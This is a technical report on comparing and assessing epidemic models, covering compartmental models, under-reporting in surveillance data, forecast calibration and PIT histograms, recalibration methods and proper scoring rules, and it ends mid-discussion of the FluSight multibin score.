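# Comparing and Assessing Epidemic Models: Calibration, Scoring and Model Selection with Partial Data

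## What epidemic models claim and what surveillance data record

An epidemic model is a set of equations or rules that describes how an infection spreads through a population, or how the number of cases changes over time. Health agencies use such models to forecast the coming weeks and to estimate the effects of a vaccination campaign or a school closure. Epidemiologists also use them to explain past outbreaks. The evidence comes mainly from surveillance data, the counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths that health authorities collect. Much of the difficulty in judging a model arises because most models describe infections, which differ from the reports counted in surveillance data.

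### Compartments, rates and the reproduction number

The SIR model, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927, divides a population of N people into compartments: susceptible (S), infectious (I) and removed (R), the last holding people who have recovered with immunity or died. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, write it as

dS/dt = −βSI/N,  dI/dt = βSI/N − γI,  dR/dt = γI.

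The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everybody else were susceptible. The factor S/N reduces that number as fewer people remain susceptible. The removal rate γ is the rate at which infectious people stop being infectious, so the average infectious period is 1/γ days. The basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, is the average number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population.

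If β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 per day, people stay infectious for five days on average and R0 is 2. Infections rise as long as R0 × S/N (the effective reproduction number) exceeds 1, so this epidemic peaks when half the population is still susceptible. By the end, about 80% of people have caught the infection. The rest escape because the number of infectious people falls to zero while some people are still susceptible.

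With many diseases some days pass between catching the infection and passing it on. The SEIR model adds an exposed compartment, E, which people leave at rate σ:

dS/dt = −βSI/N,  dE/dt = βSI/N − σE,  dI/dt = σE − γI,  dR/dt = γI.

R0 is still β/γ, but the epidemic grows more slowly because each new case takes 1/σ days on average to become infectious. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets this wait at 3.7 days and the infectious period at 2.5 days in a model of COVID-19 in London. In the plain model, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, which isn't true of any real town. The London model splits the population into 16 age groups with different contact rates and risks of death.

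### Other kinds of model

These equations are deterministic, so the same rates and starting numbers always give the same curve. In a stochastic model, a new infection occurs in a short interval dt with probability βSI/N × dt and a removal with probability γI × dt, so every run comes out differently. Chance matters most when few people are infectious. Marye, Toth and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Burden of a Measles Outbreak Revealed by Genomic and Transmission Models*, studied an outbreak that began on the Utah–Arizona border in August 2025. They used an agent-based model, a stochastic model that follows each simulated person separately, and ran 1,000 outbreaks for each of three assumptions about isolation and quarantine, always starting from one infectious person. Depending on the assumption, 22% to 39% of the runs died out before reaching ten cases. A deterministic model in which each case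 infects more than one other person cannot produce these early die-outs.

Purely statistical models leave transmission out. An ARIMA model, a standard time-series method, predicts the next count from earlier counts and its own earlier errors. Time-since-infection models include one epidemiological relationship, in which expected new infections equal the current reproduction number times a weighted sum of past infections. The weights describe how infectious people are a given number of days after catching the disease. Machine-learning models such as neural networks learn patterns from large data sets, which may include data on mobility, climate or social media. They need a lot of data, and it is usually hard to tell from them why cases should rise. Some models are hybrids, such as the neural network that Rama and colleagues trained with a penalty for departing from the SEIR equations.

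An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models into one. In April 2026, the influenza ensemble of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) drew on 40 forecasts from 31 modelling groups. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of April 8, 2026* (2026) ranks such ensembles among the most accurate forecasts of past seasons, but warns that they may miss rapid changes and that accuracy had dropped during rapid changes that season as well. Even an accurate ensemble of this kind only forecasts influenza admissions; it has no transmission rate of its own and does not explain how influenza spreads.

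### From an infection to a weekly count

A person in Toronto who caught COVID-19 in April 2020 entered the city's count of symptomatic, laboratory-confirmed cases only if they had symptoms, met the testing criteria then in force, sought care, got a test, tested positive, and the result reached Toronto Public Health. Desta, Ota and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario*, estimated the share of people who passed each step between March and May 2020.

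| Step | Estimated share who pass | Left of 1,000 infections |
|---|---|---|
| Has symptoms | 0.834 | 834 |
| Meets the testing criteria | 0.434 | 362 |
| Seeks care | 0.365 | 132 |
| Gets a test | 0.695 | 92 |
| Tests positive | 0.794 | 73 |
| Result reaches the health authority | 0.798 | 58 |

About 58 in 1,000 infections are reported, a reporting fraction of roughly 6%. Allowing for uncertainty in every share, Desta and colleagues estimate 18 infections per reported case, with a plausible range of 12 to 29.

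The figure of 18 is uncertain, mainly because the share of people seeking care who got a test is uncertain. The city's survey put that share at about a fifth. The researchers thought this too low for a pandemic, so they treated it as a minimum and took 75%, from a study of the 2009 influenza pandemic, as the most likely value. A survey of antibodies in blood samples gave about 11 infections per report, with an interval from 2 to 47.

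Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, distinguish two ways that surveillance misses infections. Under-ascertainment covers infected people who never seek care. Underreporting covers people who seek care but are not correctly diagnosed or not reported to the authorities. Better laboratory reporting reduces only underreporting. Utah and Arizona both send positive measles tests to health authorities electronically, but Marye and colleagues estimate that confirmed cases made up only about 21% to 33% of infections in an outbreak that started in a community with little contact with the health system. They reached similar totals from simulation and from virus genomes, but both methods assumed a basic reproduction number of 9, so the two estimates are not fully independent. With isolation and quarantine in the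 simulation, raising that number from 5 to 17 increased the median outbreak from 1,344 infections to 2,668.

A low reporting fraction would be a fairly minor problem if it stayed constant, because reports would still rise and fall with infections. It probably changed in Toronto, where Desta and colleagues estimate 28 infections per report up to 12 March, 20 from then until 9 April, and 14 from then until 23 May, as the rules on who could get a test changed. If 2,800 people had caught the virus every week, the weekly count would have doubled from 100 to 200, and a model with a fixed reporting fraction would have treated the doubling as growth in infections. Estimates from the antibody survey rose instead, from about 5 infections per report in March and April to about 23 in May, so even the direction of the change is somewhat uncertain. Case definitions also change. German notifications of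 *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that causes gut infections, rose slightly in 2024. *The disease and economic burden of notified and underestimated Campylobacter enteritis cases* attributes part of the rise to a definition from mid-2023 that accepted more laboratory methods, such as PCR tests.

Each step also adds delay. Rama and colleagues worked from weekly deaths in London, and their models allowed the average lag between a death and its official notification to range from one to five weeks. American hospitals report faster, since CDC's *HRD Protocol* requires them to submit data for each Sunday-to-Saturday week by the following Tuesday. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) for the week ending 21 November came out on 30 November.

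The published number is still provisional at that point. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2024) states that all its data are preliminary and may change as more reports arrive. One edition of CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* lists more than thirty states and territories in which fewer than 80% of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week. Forecasters therefore often start from figures that will later be revised. Reporting requirements can also lapse, as they did for American hospitals between May and October 2024, when CDC received admissions data only from hospitals that volunteered them.

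When counts are small, a forecaster may mistake chance variation for the start of a wave. If a district averages four reports a week and the reports are independent, chance alone will produce eight or more in about one week out of twenty. Privacy rules can also hide the smallest numbers. In Toronto's weekly testing data, all figures below six were suppressed, and Desta and colleagues entered those weeks as zeros.

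### Forecasting, fitting and explaining

Someone judging a model against such counts may want to know whether it forecasts well, fits past data, or describes transmission correctly. The answers can differ, and Rama and colleagues tested each separately. They generated artificial epidemics from the SEIR equations, with R0 at 1.5 and at 2.0, and added noise to the weekly totals. They then gave these totals to a stochastic mechanistic model and to their neural-network hybrid. Both models recovered R0 accurately and forecast better than a baseline, a simple reference forecast that uses no epidemiology. For London's first COVID-19 wave, both forecast worse than the baseline, though the hybrid's errors were smaller than the mechanistic model's.

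By design, neither model had any information about lockdown or movement, so the failure in London is not very surprising. The success on artificial data is not very surprising either, since the data came from the same equations the models assumed. Nobody knows the true R0 in London, so the estimates there cannot be checked against it, as they could be for the artificial epidemics.

A close fit to past data is weak support for an explanation, because a model with a free transmission rate for every week can follow almost any curve. In *Influencing public health policy with data-informed mathematical models of infectious diseases*, Alahmadi, Belet and colleagues point out that a good fit also does not settle the values of a model's parameters, since early in an SIR epidemic the curve of infections depends only on the difference between β and γ. They add that how much this matters depends on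 whether the modeller wants to estimate the parameters, make a prediction, or test rival mechanisms.

Comparing models also differs from assessing a single model. Gibson, Streftaris and Thong (2018), in *Comparison and Assessment of Epidemic Models*, distinguish methods that compare a model with specified alternatives from methods that test its adequacy without specifying an alternative. A comparison always selects a best model, even when all the candidates are poor. In London, for example, the hybrid model outperforms the mechanistic model, but a health agency would still have done better with the baseline. An assessment can show that the observed data would be very surprising if the model were true, but it may not identify a replacement.

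An epidemic usually happens only once, so its data provide less evidence than the number of data points suggests. Marye and colleagues simulated 3,000 measles outbreaks and discarded those that died out early, because the real one had not, but they had only one real outbreak to compare with the rest. When a real outbreak is much larger than a typical simulated one, the model may be wrong or the town may have been unlucky, and a single outcome is not enough to tell which.

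The weekly counts within an outbreak do not make up for this. This week's infections cause next week's, so a chance jump early on affects the rest of the curve, and thirty weekly counts contain much less information than thirty independent observations would. Gibson and colleagues consider treating the regions of a large epidemic as repeats of one process, but caution that local conditions may differ too much for the same model to hold everywhere.

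### Likelihood, prior, posterior and prediction

Most methods for weighing this evidence rest on a few ideas from probability, which a small example can show. A hospital admitted 10 influenza patients last week. Suppose weekly admissions either stay flat or grow by half, so the expected number this week is 10 or 15. Suppose also that the actual count follows a Poisson distribution with that mean, a standard choice for counts. This week the hospital admits 9.

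The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability that the model, with that value, gives to the observed data. The probability of 9 admissions is 0.125 if admissions are flat and 0.032 if they are growing, so the data are nearly four times as probable if admissions are flat. For an SIR model, the modeller picks β and γ, computes the curve, and multiplies the probabilities of all the observed counts. If the infections are hidden, the modeller also sums over every unseen history that could have led to the reports.

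The prior is the probability that the modeller gives to each value before seeing the data. The posterior is the probability after seeing the data, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. If "flat" and "growing" have equal priors, "flat" has a posterior probability of 79%. If the modeller initially thinks growth is three times as probable, perhaps because it is early December, the posterior probability of "flat" is only 56%. With one week of data, the posterior still depends heavily on the prior, as it often does with epidemic data.

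The predictive distribution gives the probability of each possible future count. Next week's expected number is 9 if admissions are flat and 13.5 if they are growing. Weighting these two possibilities by their posterior probabilities, starting from equal priors, gives an 11% chance of 15 or more admissions. A forecaster who was certain that admissions were flat would have put that chance at 4%. The predictive distribution includes uncertainty about the parameters as well as the scatter of the counts. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, report a growing consensus that epidemic forecasts should be probabilistic rather than a single number. Modellers can also simulate new versions of the past data in the same way and check whether the real data resemble them.

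Modellers use "calibration" in two senses. Many use it to mean estimating a model's parameters from data, as Rama and colleagues do when they re-calibrate their models every week as new counts arrive. In forecasting, it means that events occur as often as the forecast probabilities imply, so about 80% of outcomes should fall inside the 80% prediction intervals. Bracher and colleagues use it this way, alongside "sharpness", which is how narrow the predictive distribution is, regardless of the outcome. A model whose parameters were just re-estimated can still be badly calibrated in this sense, as when the hybrid model of Rama and colleagues gave overconfident forecasts of the artificial epidemics. From here on, this report calls parameter estimation "fitting" and uses "calibration" only in the forecasting sense.

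## Calibration: do stated probabilities match what happens?

A single outcome is weak evidence about calibration. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance that a hospital will admit more than 60 influenza patients next week, and the hospital then admits 70, the forecast may have been bad, or this may have been the one week in twenty when a 5% event happens. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a long run of forecasts.

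Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. This means choosing the forecaster with the narrowest distributions from among those whose stated probabilities match how often events happen. Sharpness has no value by itself, since anyone can issue a narrow interval. Bias, a tendency to forecast too high or too low, is a common form of miscalibration.

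### Coverage

The quickest check is coverage, the share of observations that fall inside a prediction interval of a stated level. A central 50% interval runs from the forecast's 25% quantile to its 75% quantile, and a 95% interval leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side. For M forecasts with interval limits ℓ and u and observed counts y, Rama and colleagues write coverage as

C = (1/M) × (number of forecasts i with ℓᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ).

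A hypothetical hospital receives 20 weekly forecasts of its admissions, each made one week ahead. In one week the forecast has a median of 40 admissions, a 50% interval of 34 to 47 and a 95% interval of 24 to 63. The hospital admits 45, so both intervals contain the observation. If it had admitted 50, only the 95% interval would have contained it. By the end of the season, 10 of the 20 counts lie inside their 50% intervals and 19 inside their 95% intervals, so coverage equals the stated probabilities of 50% and 95%.

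Twenty weeks is too little data to estimate coverage precisely, though. If the weeks are independent, 10 hits out of 20 are compatible with a true coverage anywhere from 27% to 73% (an exact 95% confidence interval), and 19 out of 20 with anything from 75% to nearly 100%. A forecaster whose "95%" intervals cover only 80% of outcomes would still get 19 or 20 hits about 7% of the time. A forecaster whose 95% intervals are perfectly calibrated would miss three or more times in about 8% of 20-week seasons.

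Successive weeks are rarely independent, which makes the estimate of coverage less precise. If the correlation between hits in neighbouring weeks is 0.5 and halves with each further week, 20 weeks give about as much information on coverage as seven independent ones. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's 50% intervals could then easily cover as little as 15% or as much as 85% of the season's counts.

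Some of this dependence is unavoidable. Four-week-ahead forecasts from successive weeks overlap, so one early wave can make several of them miss at once, however good the forecaster. One-week-ahead forecasts don't overlap, so overlap can't explain clusters of misses among them. A test by the economist Peter Christoffersen therefore requires misses to occur independently over time as well as at the right frequency. *An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues, 2026) summarises the test. Misses do cluster in practice. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (2026) reports that coverage for influenza was usually above the nominal level but dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected.

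### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) shows whether an observation outside the interval fell above or below it, which coverage does not. The PIT value is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the observed value, y. It is written u = F(y), where F is the cumulative distribution of the forecast. If the forecast gave a 70% chance to 45 admissions or fewer and the hospital admits 45 patients, the PIT value is 0.70.

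When the forecast distributions are right, a tenth of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, another tenth between the 10% and 20% quantiles, and so on, so a histogram of many PIT values is flat. *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) shows how faulty forecasts change the histogram's shape, using 100,000 simulated observations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table lists three of these faulty forecasts and the coverage each implies.

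| Forecast distribution | Fault | PIT histogram | 50% interval covers | 95% interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, SD 1 | None | Flat | 50% | 95% |
| Mean 0.5, SD 1 | Too high | Slopes down from left to right | 45% | 92% |
| Mean 0, SD 0.75 | Too narrow | U-shaped | 39% | 86% |
| Mean 0, SD 2 | Too wide | Humped | 82% | Over 99.9% |

The histogram is U-shaped when forecast distributions are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in the extremes, and hump-shaped when they are too wide, because too many land in the middle. Influenza forecasts in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) seem to have been too wide, since their 50% intervals covered 62.7% of hospitalisation counts and their 95% intervals covered 99.6%. Bias is harder to detect from coverage. If a forecast is too high by half a standard deviation,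 its 50% and 95% intervals still cover 45% and 92% of outcomes, differences too small to notice in one season, but the slope of the histogram shows both the bias and its direction.

The histogram also needs many forecasts. With 20 forecasts and ten bars, each bar should hold two on average, and any given bar has a 12% chance of being empty even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

### Counts, bias and sharpness

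Case counts are whole numbers, so F rises in jumps and the plain PIT is not uniform even for a perfect forecast. This matters most when counts are small. For example, a Poisson forecast with mean 4 assigns a probability of 0.238 to two cases or fewer and 0.433 to three or fewer. If the district reports 3 cases, that observation corresponds to the whole interval between 0.238 and 0.433.

The randomised PIT picks a point in that stretch by chance:

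u = P(k−1) + v × [P(k) − P(k−1)],

where k is the observed count, P is the forecast's cumulative probability, P(−1) is 0, and v is a random number between 0 and 1. Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, use this version, but the formula they print starts from P(k), evidently a misprint, since it can give values above 1.

The non-randomised version, the default in nfidd's *Forecast evaluation*, a set of course notes on epidemic forecasting, spreads each observation evenly over its stretch. For every forecast it uses the function

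G(u) = 0 if u ≤ P(k−1);  (u − P(k−1)) / (P(k) − P(k−1)) if P(k−1) < u < P(k);  1 if u ≥ P(k),

and then averages these functions over all forecasts. The height of each bar is the increase in the average between the bar's two edges. In the example, the single observation adds 32% of its weight to the bar from 0.2 to 0.3, 51% to the next and 17% to the one after. The result doesn't change from run to run, as the randomised histogram does.

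Funk and colleagues also measure bias, as B = 1 − [P(k) + P(k−1)]. B runs from −1, when the whole forecast lies below the observation, to 1, when the whole forecast lies above it. In the Poisson example B is 0.33, a mild overprediction. B measures how consistently a forecaster errs in one direction, not how many cases the forecasts are off by (Bosse 2025, *Scoring rules in scoringutils*).

Sharpness is measured here as the median distance of the forecast distribution from its median, divided by 0.675. For a normal distribution, this equals the standard deviation. Smaller values mean sharper forecasts.

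### Why a flat histogram is not enough

Gneiting and colleagues show that a forecaster can ignore useful information and still have a flat PIT histogram. Their simulation draws μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Here μ stands for everything a forecaster could know beforehand. An ideal forecaster uses μ and issues 95% intervals 3.9 units wide. A "climatological" forecaster ignores it and always issues the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2 and gives intervals 5.5 units wide. Over 10,000 repetitions, both forecasters have flat PIT histograms.

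The epidemic equivalent is a forecaster who looks up a hospital's weekly influenza admissions over the past ten years and issues that same distribution every week. The 95% interval might run from 0 to 130 in both July and January. If the coming years resemble the past ones, the coverage will be correct, but the interval will be too wide for planning a ward. Under the sharpness half of the rule, this forecaster ranks below any calibrated forecaster who knows the season, because knowing the season makes the intervals narrower on average.

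A more worrying case in the same simulation comes from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill. A master forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student always forecasts half a unit too high, another half a unit too low, and the third uses a distribution that is too wide. Every forecast is wrong, yet the PIT values deviate from uniformity by at most 0.0032, which is far too little to see in a histogram.

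Real epidemics can produce this kind of cancellation without any students. The hospital with perfect coverage had ten weeks of rising admissions followed by ten weeks of falling ones, and the two halves look like this:

| Where the count fell | Rising weeks | Falling weeks | All weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 95% interval | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Above the 50% interval, inside the 95% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
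| Inside the 50% interval, above the median | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Inside the 50% interval, below the median | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Below the 50% interval, inside the 95% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Below the 95% interval | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every count was above the forecast median while counts were rising and below it while they were falling. The forecaster always predicted too little change, yet a four-bar PIT histogram is flat, with five observations in each bar. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2022) describes the same pattern in some American influenza forecasters, whose PIT values are usually too high before the season's peak and too low after it.

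The remedy is to draw separate histograms for different phases and horizons. Splitting by whether admissions rose that week would make even an ideal forecaster's predictions look somewhat too low in the rising weeks, because some of those rises were larger than anybody could have foreseen. It is fairer to split by something known when the forecast was made, such as the calendar week or whether admissions rose the week before.

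### Ebola in Western Area, Sierra Leone

Funk and colleagues applied these checks to their own forecasts. During the West African Ebola epidemic, they published weekly forecasts from 28 November 2014, using an SEIR model in which the transmission rate drifts at random from day to day. Their evaluation covers Western Area, one of the worst-hit parts of Sierra Leone, where the epidemic lasted 27 weeks. Starting from the third week, they assessed 24 one-week-ahead forecasts and 21 four-week-ahead forecasts.

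They kept the model fits made at the time and ran them forward in 16 ways. The variants differed in whether the future course included chance variation, whether the transmission rate kept drifting or stayed fixed, whether they averaged its recent values, and whether the forecast started from the last data point or the one before. For comparison, they added three simpler models: an SEIR model with a constant transmission rate, a model that predicts no change in weekly cases, and an autoregressive model, which uses only earlier counts.

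To judge calibration, they used the Anderson–Darling test to check whether the randomised PIT values were uniform. They took a p-value of 0.1 or more as no evidence of miscalibration, and one of 0.01 or less as good evidence of it. The best-calibrated variant had no chance variation and kept the transmission rate at its latest value. The table compares it with the variant they published during the epidemic and with the autoregressive model. Sharpness is in weekly cases.

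| Weeks ahead | Best variant: p | Bias | Sharpness | Published variant: p | Autoregressive: p | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 91 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 61 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 150 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 77 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 230 | <0.01 | 0.02 | 90 |

At four weeks all 16 variants had p-values below 0.01, and the bias of the best one had risen to 0.40. The main reason is very likely that each forecast assumed transmission would on average stay where it was, when it was in fact declining. The estimated reproduction number fell from 2.9 in August to 0.3 in early February, as isolation beds opened and people changed their behaviour. No variant projected this decline forward, and the error grew with every week ahead. Working with the logarithm of the transmission rate also allowed some very high values.

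The p-values are less reliable than the bias figures. With two dozen forecasts, the test can miss serious faults, so a p-value of 0.26 is only weak evidence of good calibration. At longer horizons the forecasts overlap, which violates the test's assumption of independent values and makes it reject good forecasts too often. Funk and colleagues also picked the best of 16 variants after seeing the results, though they found that the ranking hardly changed from very early in the epidemic. They write that they would have noticed the problem with the published variant and switched if they had tracked calibration at the time.

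For forecasts two weeks ahead, the best variant of the Ebola model was better calibrated than the autoregressive model, but its distributions were about twice as wide, and the autoregressive model did better on a score that accounts for both calibration and width. Funk and colleagues would still require a forecast to be calibrated before it is used, because officials plan for worst cases and need the probabilities of those cases to be right.

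### Recalibration

If a forecaster's errors are regular, someone else can correct them afterwards without knowing how the model works. Suppose that in past seasons only 80% of outcomes fell below the forecaster's 90% quantile. The corrected forecast simply gives that quantile a probability of 80%. In general, if G is the cumulative distribution of the past PIT values, the corrected forecast is

F*(y) = G(F(y)).

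Rumack and colleagues tested this on 27 influenza forecasters over nine US seasons (2010–11 to 2018–19). Because the errors change with the phase of the epidemic, they corrected each forecast using PIT values from other seasons within three weeks of the same calendar week. They blended a correction taken directly from those values, a smoother one, and no correction at all. For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the PIT values became almost uniform for all but two very poor forecasters. The average gain in accuracy was about as large as the gain from shortening the forecast horizon by one week. However, they learned each season's corrections from all the other seasons, including later ones, which a health agency could not do in real time. Two seasons of training data were enough for the smoother correction to help on average.

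The method assumes that the forecaster will keep making the same errors. If a new variant, a change in testing rules or an improved model changes those errors, the correction can add an error of its own. The correction was also less reliable for the timing and height of the season's peak, where it improved the forecasts of only about three-quarters of the forecasters. Forecasts of the peak made after it has passed are nearly certain and right, which makes the forecaster look underconfident. A correction trained on those forecasts wrongly narrows the ones made before the peak.

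*Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) takes a newer approach, building on a simple rule that adjusts a forecast quantile after each outcome. For a 95% quantile, the rule might add 9.5 admissions after a week in which the count exceeded the quantile and subtract 0.5 after any other week. These adjustments balance only if the count exceeds the quantile in one week out of twenty on average, so coverage must approach 95% in the long run, however the epidemic develops, as long as the forecast errors stay bounded.

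Applied to 23 quantiles separately, the rule often puts them out of order, with the 60% quantile below the 50% quantile, for example. This happened in 87% of the weeks in COVID-19 data. Sorting the quantiles afterwards can destroy the guarantee. Ding and colleagues instead keep a hidden running correction for each quantile, publish the ordered set of quantiles closest to the corrected ones, and update the hidden corrections based on how the published quantiles performed. They tested this on 15 teams' forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in 50 US states. Averaged over the states, calibration improved for every team at every horizon from one to four weeks, while a proper score equivalent to the weighted interval score barely changed or improved slightly.

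Those series ran for 68 to 152 weeks. An outbreak as short as the one in Western Area could end before the corrections settle. The guarantee weakens further at longer horizons because each outcome arrives later. It also covers only the overall frequency, so a forecaster could meet it with quantiles that are too low in every rising week and too high in every falling one.

Past errors can also be used to set the width of intervals for quantities that nobody observes directly. In *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026), standard 95% intervals for the current reproduction number contained the true value only 51% of the time in simulated influenza. For intervals built from past errors, how often they contained the true value differed from the stated level by an average of four percentage points, across six levels from 50% to 95%. These intervals did equally well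 on real influenza data, but there they were checked against estimates made at the end of the season, which may be wrong.

Since recalibration is often possible, Milanesi and colleagues propose comparing forecasters first, across all interval widths, and recalibrating afterwards. This avoids rejecting an informative model for miscalibration that is easy to correct. The approach seems sensible for seasonal influenza, where years of past forecasts are available. A new outbreak offers few or no past forecasts to recalibrate from, so the stricter rule of Funk and colleagues looks safer.

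Recalibration does little for a forecaster who is calibrated but uninformative. A forecaster who issues the same ten-year distribution every week already has a flat PIT histogram, so a single correction for the whole year would change nothing. Separate corrections for each calendar week would help, because this forecaster's PIT values are nearly all high in January and low in July, but the improvement would come from the seasonal information they add.

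## Scoring rules for probabilistic forecasts

A health agency choosing among several forecasts needs to consider more than their calibration. A scoring rule turns a forecast and the observed count into one number that depends on both calibration and sharpness. Most of the scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

### Errors of a single number

The simplest measures compare one forecast number, ŷ, with the observed count, y. The mean absolute error (MAE) averages |y − ŷ|. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average of (y − ŷ)². The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages |y − ŷ|/y.

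Measures of point error, such as absolute error, don't account for the forecaster's stated uncertainty. Suppose two forecasters both predict 100 admissions, one with a 90% interval of 50 to 160 and the other with a 90% interval of 20 to 260. If the hospital admits 170 patients, both have an absolute error of 70, even though the first forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 160 admissions.

The best number to report also differs from one measure to the next. Suppose a forecaster believes that next week's admissions will be 10 with probability 0.4, 20 with probability 0.3, or 60 with probability 0.3. The table gives the forecaster's expected errors for three possible reports.

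| Number reported | Expected absolute error | Root of expected squared error | Expected percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.0 | 27.9 | 40% |
| 20 (the median) | 16.0 | 22.8 | 60% |
| 28 (the mean) | 19.2 | 21.4 | 100% |

The median of a forecast distribution minimizes the expected absolute error, and the mean minimizes the expected squared error. The value that minimizes the expected percentage error is the lowest of the three, because an error of a given size counts for more when the observed count is small. Bosse gives the general rule for finding this value, which is to divide the probability of each count by the count, rescale, and take the median. Few health officials would ask for that number. The percentage error is also undefined when the observed count is zero, and Bracher and colleagues point out that it is the same for a forecast of 2 deaths when 4 occur as for a forecast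 of 200 when 400 occur.

Forecasters therefore need to know in advance which error measure will be used to score them. In a simulation with 1,000 skewed observations, Bosse compares a forecaster who reports the mean with one who reports values about 10 lower. The second forecaster has a lower absolute error (32.5 against 34.5) but a higher squared error (2,290 against 2,171). The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams in one format, chose absolute error for point forecasts, so its teams should have submitted medians.

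### Proper scores

With a probabilistic forecast, the forecaster reports a whole distribution and could misreport any part of it. Write S(G, y) for the penalty when the forecaster reports the distribution G and the outcome is y. The score is proper if, for a forecaster who believes F,

E[S(F, Y)] ≤ E[S(G, Y)] for every G,

where Y is an outcome drawn from F. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when G = F. In words, nobody can expect to do better by reporting something they do not believe.

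The proof is short for a yes-or-no event. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* compares mathematical models with human experts on whether cases would reach 2, 6, 10 or 20, using the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected penalty is

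q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when p = q. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

Some sensible-looking scores fail this test. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* gives the example of the linear score, a reward equal to the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who believes an outbreak has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from reporting 70%, but 0.70 from reporting 100%.

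Propriety matters even if all forecasters report honestly. Under the linear score, a model that rounds every probability to 0 or 1 would on average score better than a model that gives the exact probabilities. Bröcker and Smith (2006), writing about weather forecasts, argue on these grounds that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts consistently, whatever their effect on forecasters' behaviour.

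### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, or log score, is −ln(p_y), where p_y is the probability that the forecast gave to the observed outcome y. For a continuous forecast, the density at y replaces p_y. A forecast that gave the outcome a 20% chance scores 1.61, and one that gave it 2% scores 3.91.

It is strictly proper because ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. If the forecaster believes the probabilities q and reports p, then honesty has an expected advantage of −Σ q ln(p/q), and

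−Σ q ln(p/q) ≥ −Σ q(p/q − 1) = 1 − Σ p ≥ 0,

where the sums run over the outcomes the forecaster thinks possible.

*Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* converts the average log score back into a probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a forecaster gave to what happened. For instance, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 in two successive weeks have a geometric mean of 0.2. The Bayes factor is also based on summed log scores.

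The log score is local, meaning it ignores how the forecaster spread the remaining probability. If a forecaster gives 45 admissions a 3% chance and 45 patients arrive, the score is the same whether the other 97% was on numbers close to 45 or hundreds away. *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2019) proves that this is essentially the only proper score with that property when there are more than two possible outcomes.

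The main practical difficulty with the logarithmic score is that the penalty is infinite if the forecast gave the observed outcome zero probability. One such week would make a whole season's average infinite. FluSight, CDC's influenza forecasting competition, therefore limited the penalty to 10. Bracher and colleagues note that this limit makes the score improper. A forecaster slightly improves their expected score by giving zero probability to any outcome they think has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance and spreading that probability over the others. This hardly matters in practice, but a second change to the score mattered more.

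### The FluSight multibin score

FluSight teams forecast the percentage of outpatient visits that were for influenza-like illness. They divided their probability among bins 0.1 percentage points wide. Until the 2018–19 season, the organisers gave credit for near misses by adding up the probability in the observed bin and its neighbours:

multibin score = ln(p_(y−d) + … + p_y + … + p_(y+d)).

FluSight used d = 5 for the percentage of visits, so eleven bins counted toward the score, and d = 1 for the week in which the season began or peaked. It omitted the minus sign, so 0 was the best possible score and −10 the worst.

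*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) shows how a forecaster could exploit this. Suppose the forecaster is sure the season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5 and thinks each equally likely. An honest forecast scores 0 if the peak comes in week 4 and ln(2/3) = −0.41 if it comes in week 3 or 5, for an expected score of −0.27. If the forecaster instead claims to be certain of week 4, the score is 0 for all three outcomes, because each is within a week of the claim.

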